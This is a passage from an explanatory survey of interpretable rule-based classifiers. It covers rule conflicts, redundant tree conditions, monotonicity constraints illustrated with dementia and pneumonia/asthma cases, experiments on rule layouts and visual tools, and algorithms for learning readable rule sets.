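Siala and colleagues applied their checks to rule sets from two software packages. Orange, a general data-mining toolkit, produced sets with 175 rules on average, and about half of all pairs of rules for different classes conflicted. In sets from Boomer, which learns rules whose effects add up, 99% of such pairs conflicted.

A pair counts if even one conceivable case satisfies both rules, so these percentages don't mean that half or nearly all cases run into a conflict. Orange's rules had at most about three conditions, so many pairs probably had no feature in common. The background knowledge in the experiments covered only the consistency of values, for example that a length of 17 can't exceed 30. Facts such as the one about unemployed people might have ruled out some of the conflicts.

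The Boomer result needs a further qualification, because two rules that push the prediction in the same direction by different amounts can count as conflicting. Boomer's models had 49 different rule outputs on average, although each model predicted a single label, so the outputs must largely be scores. Siala and colleagues acknowledge that such overlap is intentional, because combining many rules makes the model more accurate. However, the overlap means a reader can't treat any one rule as the reason for a decision.

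They also measured conflicts between anchors, the supposedly sufficient rules that the Anchor tool uses to explain single predictions. They generated anchors for four kinds of model on each of three datasets, covering income, reoffending and loans. Some anchors for different predictions conflicted in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The share of conflicting pairs ranged from 0.25% to 9.4%, and was highest for logistic regression on every dataset.

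These shares are small, but they amount to many conflicts when a method produces hundreds of rules. For a neural network that predicted income, 597 anchors contained 3,212 conflicting pairs. Each anchor may look convincing to the person who receives it, but someone who satisfies two conflicting anchors has apparently sufficient reasons for opposite predictions, and at least one anchor must be wrong about that person. Checking rules against the network itself would be better, but *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that for most such checks, no known method is fast in every case.

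Rules written by experts can also conflict. A patient with several diseases falls under several clinical guidelines, and one may allow a treatment that another prohibits. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) uses satisfiability to find pairs of conflicting recommendations.

A designer who knows about a conflict can let the user resolve it instead of relying on a hidden tie-break. The system in *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) first applies its own rules for resolving conflicts. If a contradiction remains, it shows the conflicting rules to the user, who chooses which should prevail. That choice becomes a temporary rule, which an expert then has to validate. When no regulation applies, the system reports that instead of giving a default answer. A bank could treat applicant C the same way, by showing the loan officer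 both R1 and R3. If officers nearly always chose R1, the bank would have good reason to rewrite R3.

### Redundant conditions in decision trees

A tree avoids conflicts, but its paths often contain conditions that the decision doesn't need. Izza and colleagues tested two tree-learning tools on a large collection of public datasets. On average, 32% of the paths from one tool and 47% of those from the other contained at least one redundant feature. Even in trees from methods that search for the smallest accurate tree, between 55% and 75% of paths had redundant features. Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers, each with at least one such path.

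Huang and Marques-Silva use this to build rule sets. Their program goes through the conditions on each path one by one, dropping a condition if the remaining ones still guarantee the same class. It then removes duplicate rules. The resulting set makes the same decisions as the tree and needs no default. Its rules can't conflict, because each one guarantees the tree's prediction and the tree predicts only one class for each case. Rules for the same class may overlap, which allows them to be shorter.

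Across 44 datasets, this removed about a quarter of the conditions, reducing the average from 566 to 423. In the loan tree, it removes one condition from each of paths 2, 3 and 4, so the total falls from 18 to 15. Path 2 becomes R2, path 3 becomes R3b, and path 5 becomes R3a.

The shorter rules can reveal faults that are hard to see in the tree. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples is a tree for diagnosing a severe form of meningitis from nine features. Its 13 paths contain 75 conditions, and the program reduces them to 12 rules with 44 conditions. One path tests five features, including a stiff neck and vomiting, and looks like a reasonable description of a patient. The program cuts it to two conditions, that the patient is older than five and lives in zone 0. The tree therefore diagnoses the disease in every such patient, whatever their symptoms. A doctor would be far more likely to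 object to the short rule than to the original path.

A redundant condition doesn't make an explanation incorrect, as *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) notes, and some readers may like the extra detail. But it can suggest a relationship that the model doesn't contain. Path 3 of the loan tree approves applicants with at most one missed payment, a debt of at least 45% of income, at least two years in the job and at least 10,000 in savings. A loan officer who reads only this path could reasonably conclude that high debt counts in an applicant's favor.

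## How the direction of comparisons affects expert acceptance

The direction of a comparison is whether a high or a low value of a feature counts toward the class. Path 3 of the loan tree can mislead a loan officer because of the direction of one comparison. Experts often know the right direction for a feature without having an opinion about the threshold, so direction is one of the first things they can check.

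### Four patterns that readers may question

The direction depends on the predicted class as well as the comparison sign. R1 refuses applicants with at least two missed payments, and R3 approves applicants with at most two. The signs are opposite, but missed payments count against the applicant in both rules.

A monotonicity constraint makes the expected direction precise. Let f be a model that gives riskier cases a higher output. *Talking Trees* (2025), a paper on decision trees built by language models, defines the constraint on feature i as follows:

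if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other features are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Missed payments should satisfy this constraint. Savings should satisfy the reverse, which the survey *Monotonic classification* (2018) calls an inverse constraint. People usually set constraints for only some features.

The direction of a comparison can look wrong to an expert unless all other features are held equal. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) reduced an equation with 42 features to a rule that specifies only whether each of seven features should be high or low. The rule predicts default when, among other things, the total interest received is high and the total payment is low. The direction for interest makes sense because, of two borrowers who have paid the same total, the one who paid more interest has usually repaid less of the loan itself, although paying a lot of interest sounds like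 a good sign when considered alone. Finance professionals and AI researchers found the simplified forms of such models more readable, though simplifying them also removed most of the features.

A reader may question a comparison for any of four reasons.

| Pattern | Loan example | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|
| The direction contradicts expert knowledge | Missed payments ≥ 2, approve | Doctors were less willing to use such rules |
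| The direction varies between rules | One rule refuses applicants under 21, another those over 75 | No known test |
| The rule uses an interval | Refuse loans between 5,000 and 8,000 | No known test |
| The condition is negated | "Not (missed payments ≥ 2)" | Negated statements about trees were harder to check |

Two rules may compare the same feature in opposite directions and both be correct. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of deaths from pneumonia in which body temperatures below 36°C raised the predicted risk somewhat and temperatures above 40.5°C raised it greatly. One rule for high risk could therefore test for a low temperature and another for a high one.

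The direction can also depend on another feature. In the part of the pneumonia model that combines age and cancer, risk rose with age for patients without cancer but was highest for the youngest patients with cancer, probably because they had childhood cancers. An expert who says that risk rises with age may not have thought of these patients. *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich, 2005) uses a strict definition in which an influence must hold for every combination of values of the other relevant features.

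Comparisons that vary in direction may still burden readers when many rules apply at once, as in models that add up the outputs of their rules. For this reason, the method in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* allows each original feature in at most one tree. The paper's evaluation counts the conditions a reviewer would have to read but does not test the method with readers.

An interval combines two comparisons in opposite directions. This suits a feature with a normal range, such as blood pressure, but looks arbitrary for a feature that should only raise or only lower the prediction. By contrast, a negated condition can cause difficulty only through its wording. For example, "not (missed payments ≥ 2)" covers the same applicants as "missed payments ≤ 1".

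### Lists whose rules all describe one class

Goessling and Kang (2015), in *Directional Decision Lists*, use "direction" in another sense. All the rules in their lists describe the same class, for example applicants who default. Each rule must cover cases in which that class is more likely than it is among the cases still left over. If cₖ stands for the conditions of the k-th rule and y = 1 for the class, then for every k

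P(y = 1 | not c₁, …, not cₖ₋₁, cₖ) > P(y = 1 | not c₁, …, not cₖ).

Suppose the first rule covers 20 of 100 past applicants, 60% of whom defaulted. The second covers another 20, 70% of whom defaulted. Of the remaining 60, 10% defaulted. The list is directional because each rule's default rate is higher than the rate among the applicants left after it, which is 25% after the first rule and 10% after the second. It is not a falling rule list, a stricter form in which the probabilities may never rise from one rule to the next, because the default rate rises from 60% to 70%.

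The restriction mainly helps simple search methods. In finished games of tic-tac-toe, eight rules identify every win for X, one for each line of three. A greedy search, which adds the best-looking rule at each step, tried to describe O's wins instead and got stuck on the draws. When Goessling and Kang restricted it to describing wins for X, it found all eight rules. They also used a directional list of up to ten rules to find defective fuel pumps, which performed about as well as logistic regression and random forests.

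Goessling and Kang consider these lists more intuitive because the rules can't alternate between classes. They did not test this on readers, but it is consistent with the errors students made with the alternating disease list described earlier. The restriction also doesn't stop a rule from using a feature in a way that contradicts expert knowledge.

### Dementia rules that treated mistakes as a good sign

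Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, give an example of such a list. They wanted to detect early dementia from two short screening tests, in which patients remember an address or say the months backward. Doctors normally add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold. The researchers instead had a program called FOCL learn rules from the score on each question and the patient's age, sex and education. One of its lists was:

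1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, doesn't know the date and doesn't know the name of a nearby street, predict normal.
2. Else if the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to recite the address and is over 86, predict normal.
3. Else if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, predict normal.
4. Otherwise, predict impaired.

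Four of the seven conditions have the comparison in the wrong direction. Not knowing the date or the street counts as a sign of being normal in rule 1, as do extra repetitions and old age in rule 2.

For example, a 90-year-old woman might know the date, have six years of education and need three repetitions to recite the address. Rule 2 classifies her as normal. If she performed better and needed only one repetition, none of the first three rules would apply, and the list would classify her as impaired. Anyone can apply the list correctly, but it lacks justifiability, which is agreement with what experts already know.

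### How wrong directions get into rules

FOCL builds a rule one condition at a time. It begins with the condition that best separates the class from other cases, then adds conditions to exclude the other cases that still match. Each new condition leaves fewer patients on which to base the next choice. In a small group, a question unrelated to dementia can seem informative because of a lucky guess, a scoring mistake or a misdiagnosis.

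An invented example shows how easily this happens. Suppose an unfinished rule for "normal" covers four normal patients and one impaired patient, and FOCL can choose among 20 questions. Suppose also that every patient has an even chance of answering each question correctly, whatever their health. The chance that the impaired patient gets a particular question right while the other four get it wrong is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 questions is

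1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 47%.

FOCL could then complete the rule with that question and treat a wrong answer as a sign of being normal.

Simplifying the rules removes many of the conditions that point the wrong way, but not all of them. When FOCL just ordered its rules by accuracy, the lists averaged 18.63 conditions, of which 12.13 pointed the wrong way. When it also kept only the rules, or opening parts of rules, that improved accuracy, the average fell to 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 still pointed the wrong way.

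Near-ties are the other cause of comparisons in an unexpected direction, because FOCL always picks the best-scoring condition, even when several are statistically indistinguishable. Pazzani and colleagues mention an earlier search that found more than 25,000 decision trees consistent with a set of 20 training examples, an instance of the Rashomon effect. If one of several tied conditions has the expected direction, an algorithm can choose it without losing accuracy.

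### Removing wrong-way conditions from the search

In the modified version of FOCL, the user declares the direction of features. More errors and greater age may be evidence only of impairment, and more education may be evidence only of being normal. FOCL then skips every condition that contradicts these directions. When it learns a rule for normal patients, for example, it tests only whether the number of errors is below some value. For yes-or-no features, the user declares which answer may indicate which class. The user can leave a feature unconstrained if its direction is unknown.

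In a list with two classes, checking each condition separately is enough to ensure that the whole list is monotone. If a rule classifies a patient as impaired and the patient then makes more errors, that rule still applies, because its conditions can only require many errors. No rule for "normal" higher in the list can start to apply, because its conditions can only require few errors. The patient is therefore still classified as impaired. The same reasoning covers a patient whom the default classifies as impaired.

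A model's decisions can follow the expected direction even when one of its conditions points the wrong way. In the loan tree, more debt never improves an applicant's result, yet path 3 contains the redundant condition "debt ≥ 45%" before an approval. A designer who sees a condition in the wrong direction should therefore first check whether it affects any decision.

A designer can also test the model's behavior directly. *Talking Trees* varies one feature of a test case while keeping the others fixed, and counts a violation if the prediction ever moves in the wrong direction. This check was necessary because the researchers had only prompted the language model to respect the constraints, which does not guarantee compliance the way removing conditions from the search does.

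Pazzani and colleagues compared FOCL with and without the constraints in 50 trials, each with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing. Accuracy was 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them. The constrained lists were slightly shorter, averaging 4.30 conditions, and none of their conditions violated a constraint.

They then reversed every constraint, so that greater age, for example, could count only against dementia. Accuracy fell significantly, to 88.1%, but was still higher than the 86.7% for C4.5, a standard decision tree program. It would have been hard to tell from test accuracy alone that the directions were wrong.

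### What two neurologists thought

To find out whether doctors would accept the constrained rules, the researchers had FOCL learn 16 lists with constraints and 16 without. Two neurologists saw all 32 lists in random order, each list on a separate sheet, and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients. The correlations below show only the strength of each relationship.

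| | Neurologist on the project | Outside neurologist |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness, lists without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean willingness, lists with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of willingness with violations | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The neurologist on the project had worked with the team for about a year and knew that it wanted comprehensible rules, so that neurologist's ratings may reflect what the team hoped to find. The outside neurologist didn't know the aim, yet their ratings rose by about the same amount, which makes the result more credible. Willingness was more strongly related to violations than to size, but all the lists were short, and size might have mattered more with longer ones.

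A rating of 2.38 out of 10 is still close to a refusal. One of the constrained lists suggests why:

1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, predict normal.
2. Else if the patient has more than 11 years of education and made fewer than 2 errors saying the months backward, predict normal.
3. Else if the patient has more than 17 years of education, predict normal.
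4. Otherwise, predict impaired.

Every condition has the expected direction, but the list classifies a patient with 18 years of education as normal even if she fails every question, and one with five years as impaired even if he answers every question correctly. Constraining the direction of comparisons doesn't prevent a rule from giving a feature far too much weight.

*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), by the same researchers, repeated the comparison and added a second medical problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were again more willing, on average, to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. In both studies, experts reported how willing they would be to use the rules, but neither study followed doctors using them on patients.

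### Clinicians' expectations in a prostate cancer model

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a much larger model. The team used records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict survival ten years after treatment. Five clinicians answered a survey about how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. The team discussed the features on which most of the clinicians agreed with a clinical colleague, and settled on nine that should only lower survival as they increase. The nine include age, other illnesses and several measures of how advanced the cancer was.

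The model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Without constraints, its predicted survival sometimes rose as the cancer stage or the level of prostate-specific antigen rose, even after training on 68,345 patients. Predictions moved in the wrong direction both where data were plentiful and where they were sparse, so small samples can't explain every such error, at least in complex models.

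With the nine constraints, the model's predictions matched the clinicians' expectations, and its AUC remained 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher chance of survival for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died. The constrained model did better than the unconstrained one when trained on 100 or 200 patients, and equally well when trained on more.

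In a separate experiment, six clinicians each compared the two versions for 36 patients, without knowing how the versions differed. For each patient, they saw two bar charts of the features that had most affected the prediction and chose the better one. The odds that they chose the constrained version rose by about 34% for each additional unit of difference between the two explanations, on the researchers' scale (p = 0.031). Only one clinician saw each patient, so the experiment didn't measure how far clinicians agree with one another. It also tested bar charts, not rules, so the direct evidence that experts prefer the expected direction in rules still comes from the two studies by Pazzani and colleagues.

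Monotonicity constraints can reduce a model's accuracy. Koklev (2025) measured their effect on models of credit default in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, using five public datasets and three programs that, like XGBoost, combine many trees. On large datasets, the constraints typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2%. The loss reached 2% to 3% on smaller datasets with many constrained features. Altendorf and colleagues, by contrast, found that constraints improved accuracy, especially with fewer than ten training cases. A correct constraint can make up for a lack of training data, but someone who constrains dozens of features is more likely to get one wrong.

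### The asthma rule

All of this assumes that the expert is right and the rule is wrong. A case from the mid-1990s shows that the data can contradict expert knowledge for a good reason. A large US project was testing whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A rule-learning program produced this rule:

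If the patient has a history of asthma, the risk of death is lower.

Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia. But Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the project team asked doctors about the rule, they said it was probably true of the data. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. These patients may also have sought help sooner because they paid attention to their breathing. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients overall.

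The rule was dangerous because it answered a different question from the one the hospital would ask. The records could show

P(death | asthma, usual care),

but a decision about admission depends on

P(death | asthma, treated at home).

A hospital that followed the rule might send patients with asthma home, depriving them of the care that had kept their risk low. The same rule would be accurate and useful for an insurer predicting deaths under existing care.

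The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided not to use it on patients, reasoning that if the rules had learned the asthma pattern, the network had too. According to Caruana and colleagues, they knew how to correct the network for asthma but couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could change its weight for asthma by hand.

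### What a constraint would have prevented or hidden

If the doctors had declared in advance that asthma could only raise the risk, the program would never have produced the rule. But the constraint could not have supplied the missing information about patients treated at home. Altendorf and colleagues note that when the data contradict a constraint, the best-fitting model that satisfies it gives the feature no effect. The model would then assign patients with asthma the same risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low for deciding whether to send them home. Their method can force an effect in the expected direction by requiring a minimum difference, but the designer chooses the size of that difference.

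A model can also learn the same pattern from other features. The pneumonia data included wheezing, for instance, so a model trained without the asthma variable might learn that wheezing lowers the risk. Caruana warns that deleting the asthma variable does not solve the problem, and recommends keeping it in a model that people can read and edit.

A constraint would also have hidden a useful warning. The strange rule led the doctors to explain how treatment had affected the data, and it made the team suspicious of the neural network. Two decades later, an additive model of the same kind of data assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. The 1990s rules had not revealed the chest pain pattern because none of them covered chest pain. Doctors who constrained only the features they already worried about might have missed it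 too.

In other cases, a constraint is the right fix. The additive model's predicted risk fell slightly for patients over 100, of whom there were very few, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that the fall was not real. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) removed it by enforcing monotonicity. The same model's predicted risk also rose suddenly at about age 86, perhaps because doctors treat older patients differently. A monotonicity constraint would not remove that rise, because risk is expected to increase with age.

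Noise and real patterns can both produce a condition with the wrong direction, so a designer could learn the rules with and without constraints and show experts the conditions that the constraints remove. The designer can drop a condition that rests on a handful of cases or has an equally good substitute, but needs an explanation before dropping one that many cases support, such as the asthma rule. Pazzani and colleagues planned a softer constraint, which would allow a violation only when no condition with the expected direction was informative enough. It could have allowed the asthma rule, so someone would still have had to read the rules before a hospital used them.

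## How wording and layout change the reading of a rule set

If experts misread a rule set, its designer may not need to change the rules. Reordering the conditions, rewording them or putting them in a table does not change any decision. In the main experiment on layout, such changes greatly affected how quickly people found an answer but had little effect on accuracy.

### The loan rules as text and as a table

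In the text version of the loan rules, missed payments come first in R1 but second in R3, so a reader has to find the two limits before comparing them. The table below gives each feature its own column.

| Rule | Missed payments | Debt (share of income) | Years in job | Savings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | ≥ 2 | | | | refuse |
| R2 | | ≥ 45% | < 2 | | refuse |
| R3 | ≤ 2 | | | ≥ 10,000 | approve |

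A rule applies only if the applicant meets every entry in its row, and a blank cell means any value will do. Applications that no rule covers still go to the loan officer.

The table makes the conflicts described earlier easier to spot. R1 and R3 share one column, where their limits overlap, and R2 and R3 share no columns.

Which format is faster probably depends on the question:

| Question | Likely faster | Reason |
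|---|---|---|
| What does R2 require? | Text | One sentence contains the whole rule |
| Which rules use savings? | Table | The reader scans one column |
| Which rules does this applicant satisfy? | Table | The applicant's details fit under the same headings |
| Can R1 and R3 both apply? | Table | Their limits are in the same column |
| What do the refusal rules have in common? | Table | Grouping by result puts these rules together |

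With only three rules, the differences would be small. The reasoning largely follows Yuan and colleagues, who break the reading of a rule set into steps. To estimate the result for a partly described case, a reader finds the rules that mention the known features, checks whether the values match, and compares the results of the matching rules. To describe a class, a reader looks for features and values that the rules for that class share. Columns make features easier to find, especially if the most frequently used ones come first. Grouping the rules by class makes results easier to compare.

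Columns also take up more space and can separate the conditions of a single rule. In R3, two blank cells lie between missed payments and savings. A table of 18 rules and eight features has 144 cells, and if no rule has more than three conditions, at least 90 of them are blank.

### An experiment with four layouts

Yuan and colleagues tested a rule set of that size on 338 online participants in the US and the UK. An algorithm had learned the rules from diabetes data. In a pilot test, people could guess the answers from what they knew about the disease, so the researchers invented a disease and renamed the features after minerals, such as calcium and magnesium. Each feature could be low, medium or high.

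Each participant saw the rules in one of four layouts. One was an ordinary text list, and the other three put the features in columns and showed the accepted values as written symbols, graphics, or both. The graphics used small cells whose position and color showed which values the rule accepted. All four layouts grouped the rules by predicted risk and put the most frequently used features first, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of either choice.

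After a four-minute video and a quiz, participants answered five result questions and five class questions, all scored. A result question might ask for the most common prediction among the rules that matched a person with high calcium, and a class question might ask for the most common magnesium value among the rules that predicted high risk. The text group took a little over 40 seconds per result question and around 40 seconds per class question. The table compares the other groups with the text group, using the 303 participants who remained after the researchers excluded people who answered very quickly or very slowly.

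| Layout | Result questions: time | Result questions: accuracy | Class questions: time | Class questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns with symbols | −18.4 s | +3 points | −7.4 s | 0 |
| Columns with graphics | −19.4 s | +2 points | −11.5 s | −2 points |
| Columns with both | −18.6 s | +2 points | −9.9 s | +1 point |

Columns produced nearly all the gain on result questions. Graphics saved about four more seconds on class questions, but adding symbols to them cancelled some of that saving, perhaps because people spent time reading the symbols. The researchers had expected people to feel more confident with the familiar text list, but on result questions the column groups were slightly more confident.

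Accuracy on result questions was close to 100% with every layout, so these questions could hardly have revealed an improvement. They also required less than forward simulation does, because a participant could answer by counting matching rules without working out what the model would decide. In the loan model, applicant C matches one rule for each class, so counting matches wouldn't reveal the model's decision. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well people read the rules, and that reading them better may not lead to a better understanding of the model.

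The ratings of effort are hard to interpret. The researchers report that the text group found the work slightly harder. But *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, states that a rating of 5 meant low effort, and on that scale the printed differences would mean the text group found the work easier. The large time savings are more convincing, at least for features with a few ordered values. Numerical thresholds such as "45% of income" may benefit less from graphics.

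### A matrix with a picture in each cell

*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) presents a more elaborate table for people who know their subject but not machine learning. The software fits a rule list to a black box, such as a neural network, and displays each rule as a row and each feature as a column. Where a rule has a condition on a feature, the cell contains a tiny chart of the feature's distribution, with a box over the accepted range. For R2, the box in the debt column would run from 45% to the right-hand edge. A reader can see how broad a condition is and roughly how many cases meet it, and can point at the cell to get the exact wording.

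The researchers tried the matrix on a 22-rule list that imitated a neural network for diagnosing diabetes. Rules 2 to 5 all predicted no diabetes. Because their conditions lined up, the researchers could see that the network rarely predicted the disease for patients under 32 with a body mass index below 36.5.

They then tested a 20-rule list on nine people aged 22 to 30, six of whom were computer science graduate students. Each rule had one to three conditions. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, participants did 12 tasks in about 15 minutes on average. They matched rules to written descriptions, picked out the rule with the most cases, and predicted the network's output for a given patient. They gave 120 correct answers out of 126.

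This shows that technically trained people can learn to read the matrix quickly. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the matrix works better than a text list. It also included no doctors or other domain experts, who are the intended users.

### Symbols and words that invite mistakes

Two of the six wrong answers in the RuleMatrix study came from the notation in the written descriptions. Participants read "29 < x" as "x < 29", and three people complained that such mistakes were easy to make. Ming and colleagues take this as a sign that graphics convey ranges better than text, but two errors are weak evidence for that. A simpler remedy is to put the feature first in every condition, as in "x > 29", or to use words, as in "at least 2 missed payments".

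One participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a row of the matrix must be true. Text joins the conditions with "and", though some people misread that word. A matrix has nothing between its cells, so a heading such as "All entries in a row must be true" would probably help.

Word choice may affect even people who understand the logic. Kliegr and colleagues expect words with negative associations to make a condition seem more important, and suggest replacing them with neutral ones where possible. If the bank looks at 24 monthly payments, "at least 2 payments missed" and "at most 22 payments made" describe the same applicants, but the first sounds worse. The neutral version is harder to interpret, because a loan officer has to subtract to find the number of missed payments.

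Kliegr and colleagues also expect readers to give extra weight to whatever comes first and to find a claim more plausible when redundant rules repeat it. Putting all the refusal rules at the top, as the loan table does, might therefore make the model seem stricter than it is. These predictions are as speculative as the others in their review.

### Showing coverage and error

A layout can also show how often each rule applies and how often it is wrong. In a rule list, the designer has to decide whether to count every case that meets a rule's conditions or only the cases that the rule decides. Suppose 450 of 1,000 past applicants meet both conditions of R3, but 50 of them also satisfy R1 or R2, which come earlier. R3 then decides only 400 applications, so displaying just "450 cases" would exaggerate how much R3 matters.

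RuleMatrix shows how many cases each rule decides. A vertical band to the left of the rules represents all the cases, and at each rule a branch leaves the band, its width proportional to the number of cases decided there. The band narrows toward the bottom, which reminds readers that lower rules apply only to the remaining cases.

Since the rules in RuleMatrix are a surrogate, readers need to know about two kinds of error. The rules may disagree with the black box, and the black box may itself be wrong. Fidelity measures agreement between the rule list R and the black box F:

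fidelity = (number of cases x for which R(x) = F(x)) / (number of cases).

RuleMatrix calculates how often each rule agrees with the black box on the cases it covers, and colors the figure green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80%, and red below 50%. Striped segments in a bar next to the figure mark the cases that the black box classified wrongly. A green figure doesn't mean that the rule classifies cases correctly, because the rule can reproduce the black box's mistakes.

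### Why one layout may not be enough

Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, let readers choose among three layouts of the same rules. The first was a text list with bars for coverage and error. The second was an indented list that grouped rules with the same opening condition. The third was a tree diagram with a column for each feature and larger nodes for rules that covered more cases.

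After brief training, 24 students with machine-learning experience correctly answered 97% of the scored questions about the tree diagram, even though it looks complicated. The researchers then watched seven data specialists from a banking company use all three layouts to study a model of loan defaults, in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes.

The specialists kept switching between layouts, although the researchers had expected each of them to settle on a favorite. They used the text list to read complete rules, the indented list to examine rules that began with the same condition, and the tree to compare different values of one feature. This fits the idea that the best layout depends on the question, though the researchers did not measure whether switching led to better answers.

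A better layout alone can't meet some of the needs that came up in the sessions. The specialists almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, even though some rules on the screen had more. Of the 53 questions the researchers could categorize, six were about changing a threshold, such as whether a different value would change the prediction. The specialists couldn't answer those with any of the three layouts, because the software had no way to edit a rule.

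### Sorting thousands of rules

A table with thousands of rows is useful only if readers can find the rows that matter. *RuleExplorer*, a tool by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), displays a selection of rules from models made of many decision trees and lets the reader zoom in to see similar rules. For a credit card model with 7,085 rules, a selection of 80 gave the same prediction as the full model for about 95% of test cases.

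Readers can sort the rows by coverage, by confidence or by an anomaly score, which is high when a rule's prediction is unusual for its conditions. Sorting by coverage shows what the model usually does. Sorting by anomaly score moves rare rules that a reader would otherwise never reach to the top. When a bank account manager tried this, the top rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants with low to medium incomes. It covered only one applicant, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience, whom the manager thought the bank should have rejected.

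Six experts liked the tool, partly because it resembled an ordinary data table. Li and colleagues left a comparison with other tools to future work. Each rule in such a model contributes only part of the final prediction, so a strange rule is worth investigating but may not have changed any decision.

### Feature graphs

Sirocchi and Verda draw large rule sets as graphs in which each node is a feature and the individual rules do not appear. A link between two nodes shows how much the features contribute together to the same rules, and larger nodes stand for more important features. The loan rules would give four nodes and two links, one between debt and time in the job (from R2) and one between missed payments and savings (from R3). R1 has only one condition, so it adds no link but makes the node for missed payments larger.

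To calculate a link, let c be the share of a rule's own class that meets its conditions, and e the share of all other cases that do. A feature matters to the rule if dropping its conditions lets in many cases from other classes:

p = (e without the feature − e) × c.

The rule itself has the weight q = c × (1 − e). Suppose R2 covers 30% of the applicants it should refuse and 5% of the others. Without the condition on time in the job, it would cover 25% of the others, and without the condition on debt, 35%. Then p is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 for time in the job and 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 for debt, and q is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. The strength of the link between features i and j combines all the rules:

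link(i, j) = 1 − ∏ₖ (1 − pₖᵢ × pₖⱼ × qₖ),

where k runs over the rules. Only R2 uses both debt and time in the job, so their link is 0.06 × 0.09 × 0.285, or about 0.0015. The researchers then rescale the values to add up to 100, so only relative strength matters.

An expert can use the graph to see which features matter mostly in combination. Sirocchi and Verda drew graphs for four rule sets learned from the same diabetes data. Glucose was the largest node in all of them, but a decision tree linked it strongly to age and body mass index, while a method called RIPPER linked it more strongly to the number of pregnancies. A hospital replacing an old rule set could use such graphs to choose the new one whose feature interactions are most like the old one's.

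Graphs for single classes can show which cases are hard to recognize. In a set of breast tissue samples, the rules for fatty tissue used only one measurement, and the graph had no links. The rules for two kinds of benign change that even pathologists find hard to tell apart used nearly every measurement.

Sirocchi and Verda tested the method only on data, including artificial datasets in which they knew which features worked together. They report no test with doctors or other readers. The graph also omits thresholds and whether values must be above or below them. Sirocchi and Verda interpret the link between glucose and age to mean that age predicts diabetes when glucose is high, but the link alone doesn't show whether high or low glucose matters. A graph of the dementia rules that treated mistakes as a good sign would hide that fault for the same reason, and a neurologist would have to read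 the rules to find it.

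## How algorithms learn rule sets that people can read

Tables and graphs help people read an existing rule set. Many learning algorithms are designed to produce rule sets that are easier to read in the first place, as well as accurate. These two goals often conflict, and several experiments have measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when their rules are kept short.

### From candidate rules to a rule set

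Classic rule learners such as CN2 and RIPPER build a model one rule at a time. They find a rule that works well, remove the cases it covers and repeat the search on the rest. This is fast, but the choice of each rule depends little on what the finished rule set will look like.

Many newer algorithms generate a pool of candidate rules, define a score for any set of candidates, and search for a set with a high score. Lakkaraju and colleagues generate candidates with Apriori, an algorithm that finds every combination of conditions that holds for at least a minimum share of cases. They set that minimum at 1% in their experiments. If only 60 of a bank's 10,000 past applications combine high debt with a new job, Apriori drops that combination. It also skips every longer combination that contains it, because adding a condition can't make a combination more common.

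The program then pairs each surviving combination with every class (Filip and Kliegr, 2019, *PyIDS*). The pool therefore contains both "if missed payments ≥ 2, refuse" and "if missed payments ≥ 2, approve", and the program uses the score to choose between them. A medium-sized dataset can yield millions of rules with at most three conditions (Wang, *Multi-value Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification with Feature-Efficient Representations*). Even 100 candidate rules allow about 10³⁰ different rule sets, so no program can try them all.

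### The seven terms of Interpretable Decision Sets

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, Interpretable Decision Sets, scores a rule set on seven terms. The table applies them to the three loan rules and applicants A, B and C, assuming that the bank should have refused A and C and approved B.

| Term | What it rewards | Count for the loan rules |
|---|---|---|
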